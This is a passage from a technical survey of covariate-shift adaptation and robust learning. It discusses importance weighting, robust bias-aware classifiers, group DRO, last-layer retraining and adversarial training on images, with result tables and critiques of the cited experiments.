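| Task | Always the larger class | RBA | Kernel mean matching | Double weighting, D = 1 | Double weighting, D chosen by the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing or science | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Computing or talk | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Recreation or science | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Recreation or talk | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
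| Science or talk | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.20–0.22 | 0.20 |

(The range in the last row covers values of D from 1 to 1.6. At exactly 1 the error was 0.22.)

On the task of telling computing from talk, double weighting had an error of 0.11, while every rival had 0.34 or more. Most of that gain doesn't depend on weighting both sides, because the error is already 0.17 at D = 1, where the weights are those of ordinary kernel mean matching. Across the five tasks, the average error falls from 0.38 with kernel mean matching to 0.20 at D = 1, and then to 0.17 with the chosen D. The larger drop must come from the minimax risk classifier itself, perhaps from its separate penalty on each feature, which suits data where many words are uninformative. The comparison on real datasets doesn't include an unweighted classifier, so it doesn't show how much adaptation these tasks needed.

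A method of this family can therefore run on data with a thousand input features and still give useful predictions. The number of examples is a tighter limit, because finding the weights requires a matrix of similarities between all source and target examples. This matrix has 4 million entries for 2,000 messages and would have 10 billion for 100,000.

### When weights can help at all

Importance weights are useful only if another model in the class would do better on the target than the ERM solution. Wen, Yu and Greiner turned this into a test in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions* (2014). Their adversary reweights the training data with a smooth function of the inputs, built from Gaussian bumps. A model is dominant if no other model in the class has a lower expected loss under any reweighting the adversary can make. They prove that, under mild conditions, the ERM solution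 is dominant whenever a dominant model exists.

The test compares the worst-case losses of two models, one trained by ERM and the other against the adversary. If the ERM model's worst-case loss is clearly higher, no model is dominant and weighting may help, depending on the shift.

Wen and colleagues applied this to ten datasets with 6 to 60 inputs and 208 to 1,523 examples. With linear models, the difference was significant on only two, Liver disorders and Auto-mpg. It was no longer significant with more flexible Gaussian-kernel models, so changing the model was an alternative to weighting. They then shifted the data and tried several weighting methods. Weighting lowered the loss on the same two datasets. On the others it brought no significant gain and sometimes raised the loss, which they attributed to noise.

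This agrees with the theory that weights matter when the model is wrong, but the test's result depends on the width of the bumps. Wen and colleagues chose a medium width because the test would have flagged every dataset with a stronger adversary and none with a weaker one. For the classification datasets, they also built the shifted test sets using weights from the same kind of adversary, so some agreement between the test and the outcome was to be expected. Auto-mpg is better evidence because its shift comes from where the data were collected.

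### Is the RBA line only for low-dimensional data?

Wang and colleagues wrote in 2020 that this line of work is "only suitable for low-dimensional data". The table lists the experiments above, with the datasets of Wen and colleagues for comparison.

| Study | Dataset | Inputs | Examples | How the shift arose | How the ratio was obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Ziebart, 2014 | Car | 6 | 1,728 | Random sampling rule | From the known rule, with bounds |
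| | Nursery | 8 | 12,960 | Same | Same |
| | Tic-tac-toe | 9 | 958 | Same | Same |
| | Mushroom | 22 | 8,124 | Same | Same |
| Liu and Ziebart, 2017 | Vertebral | 6 | 310 | Split on a feature, then uneven sampling | Logistic regression |
| | Seed | 7 | 210 | Same | Same |
| | Vehicle | 18 | 946 | Same | Same |
| | Spam | 57 | 4,601 | Same | Same |
| | Documents | 200, compressed from over 20,000 | About 20,000 | Change of language | Same |
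| Segovia-Martín and colleagues | Blood | 3 | 748 | Uneven sampling around a median | Log-linear model for RBA; kernel matching for double weighting |
| | Haberman | 3 | 306 | Same | Same |
| | Breast cancer | 9 | 683 | Same | Same |
| | Ringnorm | 20 | 7,400 | Same | Same |
| | 20 Newsgroups, five tasks | 1,000 | 7,205 to 8,843 | Passage of time | Same |
| Wen and colleagues | Eight classification datasets | 6 to 60 | 208 to 1,000 | Test points filtered with an adversary's weights | Several estimators |
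| | Auto-mpg | 6 | 392 | Place of collection | Same |
| | Cancer survival | 40 | 1,523 | Split by sex or by stage | Same |

The statement fits the results for plain RBA with a ratio estimated beforehand. In Liu and Ziebart's two papers, RBA beat a uniform guess on all seven datasets with 6 to 22 inputs. With 57 inputs it violated its own bound, with 200 it was close to uniform, and with 1,000 its error was between 0.40 and 0.42.

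But these experiments can't show that dimension caused the failures, because none of them added inputs while keeping the shift and the source of the ratio fixed. In the table, the four datasets with a nearly known ratio all have 22 inputs or fewer, and the two with the most inputs have natural shifts, which may not be covariate shifts.

The statement is too broad as a claim about the whole family, since double weighting later worked on 1,000 inputs. But those inputs were words selected as the most informative, and there were far fewer of them than the 150,528 coordinates of a photograph, the kind of data for which Wang and colleagues designed their own version.

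### What the design leaves untested

When the experimenter samples on the inputs alone, the labelling rule cannot change. This is the methods' main assumption, so the UCI results do not show how the methods rank when it is false. Artificial shifts can also be mild. If Segovia-Martín and colleagues drew 70% of the source and 30% of the target from above the median, the true ratio of target to source density takes only two values, 0.43 and 2.33, and 1,000 weighted source examples have an effective sample size of about 570. These figures are the same for 3 inputs or 3,000, so such scenarios cannot show how small shifts compound across inputs, the effect that makes high dimensions hard in theory.

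Knowing the ratio avoids having to estimate it, which is the difficult step in theory. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* notes that using an estimated ratio can degrade importance weighting unless the estimate is accurate enough, and RBA's result on Spam suggests that it has a similar weakness. Bounding the ratio helps in practice because it stops one bad density estimate from making RBA's predictions uniform or certain. It also means that the classifier in the 2014 experiments differs slightly from the one in the theorem. The success of that classifier is evidence for RBA with a good, bounded ratio, which few practitioners have.

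Tuning is harder to judge because ordinary cross-validation favours settings that suit the source. To tune RBA, Liu and Ziebart (2017) therefore weighted the losses on held-out source examples by the density ratio. This gives an unbiased estimate of the target loss if the ratio is right, but they concede that its variance can be large, and each fold contains only 20 of the 100 examples. An error in the ratio can harm both training and the choice of settings.

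The lack of target labels also makes it hard to choose features that provide enough constraints without overfitting. *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* reports that having too few constraints hurts RBA more when the bias is larger, and that the right kernel depends on the problem because too flexible a kernel overfits.

Segovia-Martín and colleagues report the most encouraging result. Their rule for choosing D needs no target labels, and with 0–1 loss the error was never more than 0.02 above that of the best D they tried. However, on most of the datasets, any D from about 3 upwards gave nearly the same error, so a poor rule for choosing among those values would have added little error.

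## Experiments with weights, groups and learned density ratios in deep networks

To bring the RBA classifier to photographs, Wang and colleagues trained two neural networks together. The label network turns an image into a list of features φ(x) and gives each class y a score, θ_y·φ(x). The domain network estimates the probabilities τ_s(x) and τ_t(x) that the image came from the source or the target. The prediction combines them:

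P(y|x) is proportional to exp( (τ_s(x)/τ_t(x)) · θ_y·φ(x) )

This is the RBA formula with a classifier's estimate in place of 1/w(x). Each batch holds equal numbers of source and target images, so the estimate needs no correction for sample size.

As in the original method, the label network needs only source labels, but it now adjusts the features as well as θ. The domain network learns to tell source images from target images and now also receives a gradient from the label loss, whereas earlier versions estimated the ratio first and then kept it fixed. Wang and colleagues also added a setting r, between 0 and 1, that discourages extreme confidence. At test time, the method divides every score by 1 + r.

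### Accuracy and calibration

The main accuracy test was VisDA, in which a network learns twelve kinds of object from synthetic images and is tested on real photographs. Wang and colleagues combined their classifier with self-training, in which the network labels the photographs it is most confident about, adds them to its training set and trains again. Any confident mistakes also become training data, so better confidence estimates should help.

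With self-training, the new classifier reached an average accuracy of 83.75%, compared with 78.1% for CRST, a self-training method that also discourages overconfidence, and 82.4% for the best other method listed. When both methods started from a stronger pretrained network, the lead over CRST shrank from 5.6 points to about one (85.25% against 84.21%). Much of the accuracy came from self-training, since the new classifier scored 62.84% without it, against 55.04% for a network trained only on the source data.

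Calibration means that predictions made with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Expected calibration error sorts predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. On VisDA, again without self-training, this error fell from 9.58% to 2.15%. Temperature scaling, which divides every score by one number, reached 2.14%, but Wang and colleagues chose that number with the help of target labels. (The same comparison credits temperature scaling with an accuracy of 77.07%. That can't be right if it rescaled the source-only network, because dividing all the scores by one number never changes the top label.)

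They also tested calibration with a DenseNet121 network on ImageNetV2, a newer test set built to resemble the ImageNet photographs. Each image has a human selection frequency, the share of people who agreed that it shows its labelled class. The table gives the calibration error at three levels of agreement, and the average learned ratio τ_s/τ_t.

| Human selection frequency | Ordinary network | Temperature scaling | Learned ratio method | Average ratio |
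|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.269 | 0.262 | 0.013 | 0.686 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.134 | 0.128 | 0.001 | 0.692 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.002 | 0.693 |

The improvement is very large, but the ratio probably doesn't explain it. With a score gap of 2 between two classes, a ratio of 0.686 gives the likelier class a probability of 0.798, and a ratio of 0.693 gives it 0.800. Ratios may vary more between individual images than between these averages, but some other part of the training may account for most of the improvement. The errors are also suspiciously small. Even with 5,000 images at each level and an accuracy of 70%, chance alone would typically produce an error of about 0.005 in a perfectly calibrated network.

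The evidence that the domain network helps is better on VisDA, where self-training did worse with the ratio fixed at 1. Wang and colleagues also used their classifier in FixMatch, a method that learns from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. With 4,000 labelled images from one collection, accuracy on another rose from 59.6% to 69.4%. With 40 labels it rose from 23.5% to 63.7%, but their version started from a network that FixMatch had already trained, so the comparison may not be fair.

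### What remains of the guarantee

Wang and colleagues report that their learned ratios generally stayed between 0.1 and 10. If these were the true ratios, no classifier could correctly tell synthetic images from photographs more than 91% of the time when the two are equally common. A modern network can probably do much better. Wang and colleagues say that the ratios may not match the true ones and should not be used where true ratios are required.

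A check on ImageNetV2 shows that the learned density ratios are inaccurate. Multiplying 1/w(x) by the target density gives the source density, so the true 1/w(x) averages at most 1 over the target distribution. But the learned values of 1/w(x) for AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet50 averaged more than 1.1 at every level of human agreement.

The modest range is useful in practice. If the true 1/w(x) is a billionth, the correct RBA prediction is uniform, whereas a ratio of 0.1 and a score gap of 2 still give a probability of 0.55. Wang and colleagues attribute the range to the gradient from the label loss. That gradient always pushes the ratio down when the two classes score 1 and −1, but pushes it up when they score 0 and −2, even though both pairs give the same predictions at any ratio. The derivation replaces an average over unknown target labels with a measured source average, which is valid only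 when the ratio is already correct. When the ratio is being learned, the result is no longer the gradient of the target loss.

The minimax guarantee no longer holds with these changes. It bounds the expected target loss by the entropy of the predictions, and its proof needs the ratio to convert target averages into source averages. In the earlier two-group example, 90% of source patients recovered, and older patients made up 20% of the source and 80% of the target. If the learned ratio were 1 for both groups, the classifier would predict 0.9 for everyone, with an entropy of 0.325. But the source average is also consistent with every younger patient and only half the older ones recovering, in which case the expected target loss would be 0.98.

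Limiting the ratio does not necessarily destroy a guarantee. Double weighting also limits it, but compensates by changing the weights on the training examples, whereas Wang and colleagues changed only the target side. Self-training further weakens the case for a guarantee, because the measured averages then include labels that the network guessed. Wang and colleagues' results therefore support adjusting confidence with a learned measure of familiarity, but provide little evidence about how the minimax classifier itself would perform on photographs.

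### Why weights fade

Importance weighting has a different problem in deep networks, which remains even when the weights are exactly right. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in the CIFAR-10 photographs, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data the effect had almost gone. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test labels, while networks with the same weights and different random starting points agreed on 78%. (A majority vote over nine runs helped the first figure.)

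A small example shows how this happens. Nine cats are at position 0 on a line and one dog is at position 1. A logistic curve models the probability of "dog", and the boundary is the point where the curve crosses one half. For each steepness of the curve, the table gives the boundary that minimises the weighted log loss.

| Steepness | Equal weights | Dog counts 9 times | Dog counts 256 times |
|---|---|---|---|
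| 5 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Once the boundary separates the two animals, a steeper curve always has a lower loss, so training keeps making it steeper and the weights matter less and less. In the limit, the boundary lies midway between the nearest points of the two classes. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) explains that a weight of 9 is the same as repeating a point nine times, which does not move the widest gap between the classes. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal theory of the effect.

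*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the argument to weights that change during training, as they do in most forms of DRO. The proof is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and more coordinates than examples. Every training step adds a combination of the training inputs to the model's coefficients. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the labels exactly, so the weights can change how training reaches that solution but not which solution it reaches. Zhai and colleagues demonstrated this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, with 784 pixels each. ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all ended with the same coefficients.

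High dimension matters here because it lets the model fit every training example. A model with fewer parameters than examples usually has to make errors somewhere, and the weights determine where. Zhai and colleagues prove a similar result for very wide networks trained with squared loss, but they assume that training continues indefinitely, and practical networks may not behave like very wide ones. The effect of the weights can also outlast normal training. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases, predictions under the more extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle, while practitioners typically use three or four.

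### Making the weights count

Stopping early is the simplest remedy, since it ends training while the weights still have an effect. L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared size of the coefficients, prevents the curve in the example from becoming arbitrarily steep. Byrd and Lipton found that this penalty restored some of the weights' effect, but that dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Batch normalisation also seemed to restore some of the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) describes a small replication on CIFAR-10 in which the weights again mattered mainly early in training.

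Byrd and Lipton object that regularisation makes the effect of the weights depend on an unrelated setting, the strength of the penalty. A density ratio of 9 has a definite meaning, but its effect on the network now varies with that strength. The penalty must also be strong for the weights to matter. Zhai and colleagues proved that if a wide network trained with squared loss and a penalty still reaches a training error below ε, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most a constant multiple of √ε.

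The weights lose their effect because log loss falls exponentially as a correct prediction becomes more confident. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues avoided this by replacing the exponential tail with one that falls like a power of the margin. In the cat-and-dog example, a loss of one over the margin puts the boundary at 0.75 with equal weights, 0.50 when the dog counts nine times and 0.16 when it counts 256 times. These positions don't depend on how steep the curve is.

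The experiments used networks that fit every training image, trained on either 5,000 cats and 500 dogs from CIFAR-10 or a small sample of celebrity portraits. With the same weights, the new loss beat log loss by as much as 9% in test accuracy. Weights larger than the density ratio worked even better, as the theory had suggested. But tuning also mattered a lot. One rival loss scored 58.6% on the cats and dogs with settings from its published range, then gained 10 points after a wider search, which put it 2 points ahead of the new loss.

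Discarding examples can work where weighting fails, though it loses data. Suppose 5,000 cats follow a bell curve centred at 0 and 500 dogs follow one centred at 10, both with standard deviation 1. The most dog-like cat will be near 3.7 and the most cat-like dog near 7, so the midpoint of the gap between them is about 5.3. Weighting doesn't move this midpoint, but dropping all but 500 cats typically removes the most extreme ones and moves it to about 5. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments too, removing examples from one class clearly changed the predictions, while weighting the classes to undo the imbalance did not.

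### Group DRO

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, ran into the same difficulty with group DRO and found a way around it. They defined each group by a label and an attribute that often accompanies that label but shouldn't determine it. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, so a network can classify most images correctly from the background alone. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and 1,387 of the 162,770 portraits show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are a misleading clue.

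The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it raises the weight of a group with a high loss by an exponential factor, rescales the weights to sum to 1, and updates the network using the weighted loss. This adds less than 5% to ordinary training time. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, standard settings | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
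| Group DRO, standard settings | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| ERM, strong L2 penalty | 21.3 | 37.8 | – |
| Group DRO, strong L2 penalty | 84.6 | 86.7 | – |
| ERM, early stopping | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

With standard settings, ERM and group DRO both fit nearly every training example in every group, so even the largest group loss is near zero and group DRO has almost nothing to correct. The poor results come from overfitting to the small groups. Strong regularisation forces the network to make training errors, and the objective determines which group they fall in. With the strong penalty on CelebA, worst-group training accuracy was 40.4% for ERM and 93.4% for group DRO. With early stopping, average test accuracy was up to about 3 points lower for group DRO than for ERM.

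Small groups still overfit more, so Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of examples in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and would add 0.04 to the loss of a group of 3,000. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

A strong penalty does not reliably improve worst-group accuracy. Dan tried several strengths on Waterbirds, and none raised group DRO above the 64.5% it reached without a penalty. The strongest lowered it to 38.0%. Early stopping gave 79.9%. On CelebA a moderate penalty gave 83.1%, but one about three times as strong gave only 50.6%. Sagawa and colleagues used a different range of strengths, which may explain why their Waterbirds results differ, but a practitioner would still have to search for a strength that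 works.

### Simpler rivals

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. A simpler method uses the same labels to weight each group by the inverse of its size, or to sample equally from every group. Sagawa and colleagues tuned this simpler method as carefully as their own. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, against 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI it reached 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4%, while group DRO reached 77.7%. In Dan's experiments with early stopping, group DRO was 7 points better than the simpler method on CelebA but nearly 4 points worse on Waterbirds. Most of the gain over ERM on the two image tasks therefore comes from balancing the groups.

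Fixed weights can't always reproduce the group DRO solution. Suppose one model has losses of 0 and 1 on two groups, another has 1 and 0, and a third has 0.6 on both. Group DRO picks the third. Under any fixed weights that add up to 1, one of the first two has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, so weighting never picks the third. Sagawa and colleagues give an example of this kind and prove that suitable weights exist when the problem is convex, though finding them requires solving the DRO problem.

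Last-layer retraining needs fewer group labels. It trains a network by ERM, then refits only the last layer from scratch on held-out examples. In the original version, deep feature reweighting (DFR), the held-out set contains equal numbers from each group. The method assumes that the network has learned features of both the bird and the background, but that its last layer relies too much on the background. It can't correct a network that hasn't learned the bird features.

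Retraining sometimes helped even when the held-out set seemed as unbalanced as the training data. Experiments by Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, suggest that the gains came from better group balance in the held-out set. Retraining on a held-out set with the same group proportions as the training set did not improve on ERM, while retraining on a better-balanced set greatly improved worst-group accuracy. They also looked at the geometry of the learned features but found no explanation there.

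*Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) reports that DFR kept its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA when the same total number of held-out examples was divided unequally among the groups. This matters when examples from the small group are expensive to collect. The table compares that paper's CelebA results for the standard allocation with the tuned results of Sagawa and colleagues.

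| Method | Group labels used in fitting | Worst-group accuracy on CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 47.8% |
| Balanced sampling of groups | All training examples | 83.3% |
| Group DRO | All training examples | 88.9% |
| DFR | Held-out examples only | 87.5% |
| SELF (last-layer retraining) | A proxy for groups | 82.6% |
| AFR (last-layer retraining) | None | 80.7% |

The smallest group has 180 test portraits, so an accuracy near 88% has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The difference between group DRO and DFR is well within that, and the two results come from different studies. On this dataset, then, logistic regression on frozen features, which takes little compute, does about as well as group DRO.

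### A few groups instead of many pixels

In Waterbirds, the group DRO adversary chooses only the shares of four groups, even though a photograph may have 150,528 coordinates. The shares must add up to 1, which leaves three free numbers. If a group makes up 1% of the source and 25% of the target, the density ratio is 25 for every image in it, so there is no need to estimate a density over pixels. Sagawa and colleagues describe their uncertainty set as wider than the usual divergence ball but with fewer degrees of freedom.

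The simplification requires the images within each group to keep the same distribution, and it works only when there are few groups. Ten yes-or-no attributes and two classes make 2,048 groups, which leaves about two images per group in a dataset the size of Waterbirds. Even with four groups, a very large network's performance on waterbirds on land depends on what it can learn from 56 images.

The distribution within a group can also change between training and use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests this by shifting the mix of species among the minority birds. Worst-group accuracy dropped notably for most existing methods. One that had scored slightly higher than the paper's own method on the original data fell by about 34.7%. The paper proposes letting the adversary change the distribution inside each group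 as well as the group shares, which restores some of the freedom the adversary lost when the groups were specified.

### When nobody has named the groups

Without group labels, a method has to estimate which examples belong to a neglected group, usually from their losses. CVaR and the chi-squared ball use the losses directly, but in a network that fits every training example, all the losses are close to zero and barely distinguish one example from another. Just Train Twice first trains a network by ERM to find the examples it misclassifies, then trains a second network with more weight on those examples.

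Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) identifies a network's mistakes on held-out examples, which the network could not have memorised. It then retrains the last layer with each example weighted in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label, and also corrects for class size. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. Hill and colleagues found that this weighting works mainly by balancing the groups indirectly.

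Balancing the classes can have a similar effect. In the celebrity sample that Wang, Chatterji and colleagues used, 33 of 3,255 portraits showed blond men and 468 showed blond women. Giving blond and dark hair equal weight raises blond men's share of the total weight from 1% to 3.3% without using gender labels. This is still far below the 25% they would have if all four hair and gender groups were weighted equally, because balancing the classes doesn't change the ratio of blond women to blond men.

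Inferring groups from a network's mistakes makes wrong labels a problem again. If a landbird is mislabelled "waterbird" and the network classifies it correctly, the network gives the stated label a low probability, so AFR raises the weight of that image. Hill and colleagues note that Waterbirds contains some wrong labels. If five of the 56 images in the group of waterbirds on land were mislabelled, they would make up 9% of the group.

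Choosing when to stop training is also harder without group labels. Sagawa and colleagues picked the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires labeling that data by group. In Dan's CelebA runs without a penalty, group DRO's worst-group accuracy averaged 85.2% between epochs 11 and 20 but 49.5% over the last ten epochs. Average accuracy would be a poor guide to this drop, because blond men make up less than 1% of the training portraits.

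## Experiments with adversarial training on images and language models

Group DRO works on photographs because its adversary controls only a few group shares, whereas the adversary in adversarial training controls every pixel. Adversarial training is the main worst-case method for inputs with many coordinates. It needs no density ratio because it does not depend on how probable the altered images are.

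### How the training works

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave adversarial training its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. An inner loop changes the images, and an outer step changes the network.

The inner loop starts at a random point within the allowed distance of each image. It computes the slope of the loss with respect to every pixel, moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has passed the limit. One round is

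x′ ← Π[ x′ + a · sign(slope of ℓ(θ; x′, y) at x′) ]

where x′ is the altered image, a is the step size and Π is the pulling back, or projection. After several rounds, the outer step treats the altered images as ordinary training data and adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on them.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues let each pixel change by up to 8/255 of the brightness range and searched for the most harmful change in seven steps of 2/255. In a linear classifier, the most harmful direction for each pixel never changes, so one large step would find the exact worst case. In a deep network, that direction can change as the image changes, and smaller steps let the search adjust. Networks trained against a one-step search at this limit resisted that search but not the multi-step version.

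Danskin's theorem explains why it works to adjust the weights as if the altered image were fixed, even though the worst point changes with the weights. At the worst point, no small permitted move raises the loss, so the shift in that point changes the loss much less than the new weights do. The theorem requires a smooth loss and an exact maximum, but a ReLU network's loss is not smooth and a short search finds only an approximate maximum. In the experiments, the loss on altered images still fell steadily.

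The search can miss the worst point but cannot find a loss above the true maximum, so training minimises an underestimate of adversarial risk. To see how large the gap might be, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. Another gradient-based search would therefore probably not find much higher losses, though isolated worse points may exist.

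The method can handle many coordinates because one backward pass through the network gives the slope for all 150,528 coordinates of a photograph, with an amount of computation comparable to running the network. The search then needs only a few steps, whereas a grid over the same coordinates would be far too large to search. Training still becomes much slower. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the computation for a training iteration with a ten-step search at nine times that of an ordinary one.

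### Robust accuracy since 2017

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after an attack. The CIFAR-10 network of 2017 had a robust accuracy of 45.8% at 8/255. Its accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy) was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Training against the multi-step search also required a large enough network, since very small ones ended up predicting the same class for every image.

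Researchers now mostly measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and compare results on a public leaderboard, RobustBench. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists results from the leaderboard, and the best for CIFAR-10 is MeanSparse, with 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy. MeanSparse is a variant of the WideResNet-94-16 architecture that Bartoldson and colleagues had used to reach 73.71% robust accuracy. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), Huang, Chen and Lin got higher clean accuracy with a much smaller network. They trained it to resist attacks and to match the internal features of an image generator.

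The usual perturbation limit for ImageNet is 4/255. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a billion-parameter vision transformer on more than a billion captioned web images.

| Test | Network | Parameters | Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | Over 316 million | 300 million synthetic, plus CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
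| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-B/2 (Huang and colleagues) | About 86 million | 50 million synthetic, plus CIFAR-10 | 95.1% | 72.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ConvNeXt-B, pretrained (Huang and colleagues) | 89 million | 4 million synthetic, plus ImageNet | 76.3% | 56.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-g/14 (Wang, Li and colleagues) | 1,013 million | Over 1 billion from the web, plus ImageNet | 83.9% | 71.0% |

*Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.54% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack. That is the highest figure here, but the 71.0% result comes from a test on 5,000 images and has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the difference between the two is within sampling error.

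Robust networks are less accurate on clean images. Bunzel compared 184 of them with ordinary networks, using the same architecture in about half of the comparisons and a similar one in the rest. On average, the robust networks' clean accuracy was lower by 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and only 500 training images for each. When only exact architecture matches are counted, the CIFAR-100 gap falls to 14.0 points and the other two hardly change.

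### What more data and compute buy

Wang, Li and colleagues varied the size of the network, the amount of data and the length of training. To reduce computation, they did most of the training on small images with a one- or two-step search, then finished briefly at full size with three steps. They estimate that their largest run would otherwise have needed about 20 times as much computation. The table gives accuracy under a 20-step search at 4/255.

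| Network | Data besides ImageNet | Relative compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | None | 3.4 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | None | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | 13 million labelled images | 3.4 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 13 million, trained for longer | 6.8 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | 13 million, trained for longer | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
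| ViT-H/14 | Over 1 billion web images | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

From the first row to the last, robust accuracy rose by about 2.5 points per doubling of compute. But enlarging only the network soon stopped helping. Moving from ViT-L to ViT-H added 0.2 points with ImageNet alone and 2.2 points with the larger labelled set.

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula to a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, with networks of 6 to 316 million parameters and 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. For good synthetic images it has the form

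loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and E is the loss that no amount of either would remove. The formula had practical value. It indicated that the previous record network was too large for its compute budget, and a network less than a third of its size, trained on more images with the same compute, beat it by about one point.

The formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Their best network took a little over 10²¹, so the second prediction extrapolates across nearly nine orders of magnitude. The predicted limit depends on the choice to include a constant E in the formula.

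A small human study gives the limit some independent support. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network got wrong. They judged 727 invalid, because the attack had blurred the object beyond recognition or made it look like something else. Assuming people would recognise every image the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%. However, the same people misclassified more than a tenth of the 2,629 images before the attack, so some of the shortfall comes from tiny, unclear photographs. Most of the network's errors were on valid images. When the invalid images are excluded, the network scores 79.5% and people about 96.5%.

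A robust network may also sort images differently from people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) draws this conclusion from four robust ImageNet classifiers, including one with 198 million parameters that kept about 60% accuracy under attack.

### Do the theorems explain the trend?

In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, robust classification needs more examples than ordinary classification, and in practice more data improves robust accuracy more than clean accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 results that Huang and colleagues collected, a network trained without synthetic images had 84.6% clean and 55.3% robust accuracy. A similar network trained with 20 million synthetic images had 92.4% clean and 67.3% robust accuracy, gains of about 8 and 12 points.

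The theorem doesn't fully explain this gain. The generator learned from the same 50,000 photographs, so its images contain no new evidence about the world, and Carmon and colleagues' proof that unlabelled data can close the gap assumes fresh inputs. The synthetic images may instead help by reducing overfitting. In ordinary adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often starts to fall while the training loss is still improving, and Huang and colleagues call large amounts of synthetic data arguably the most effective remedy so far.

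Bubeck and Sellke's law, which says that fitting noisy labels smoothly takes a number of parameters proportional to the number of examples, has a similar problem. Bartoldson and colleagues found that with good data, parameters and examples should grow at about the same rate, but they point out that this is also true of ordinary language-model training, which has no adversary. The law also concerns models that fit their labels to below the noise level, and a network that sees hundreds of millions of images about once each may not do that.

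### Larger and different perturbations

Adversarial training against changes up to a given size doesn't guarantee robustness to larger ones. On MNIST, the network of Mądry and colleagues kept 89% accuracy when pixels could change by 0.3, the limit used in training, but its accuracy dropped sharply when the limit was raised slightly. No training could maintain accuracy at much higher limits, because an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey.

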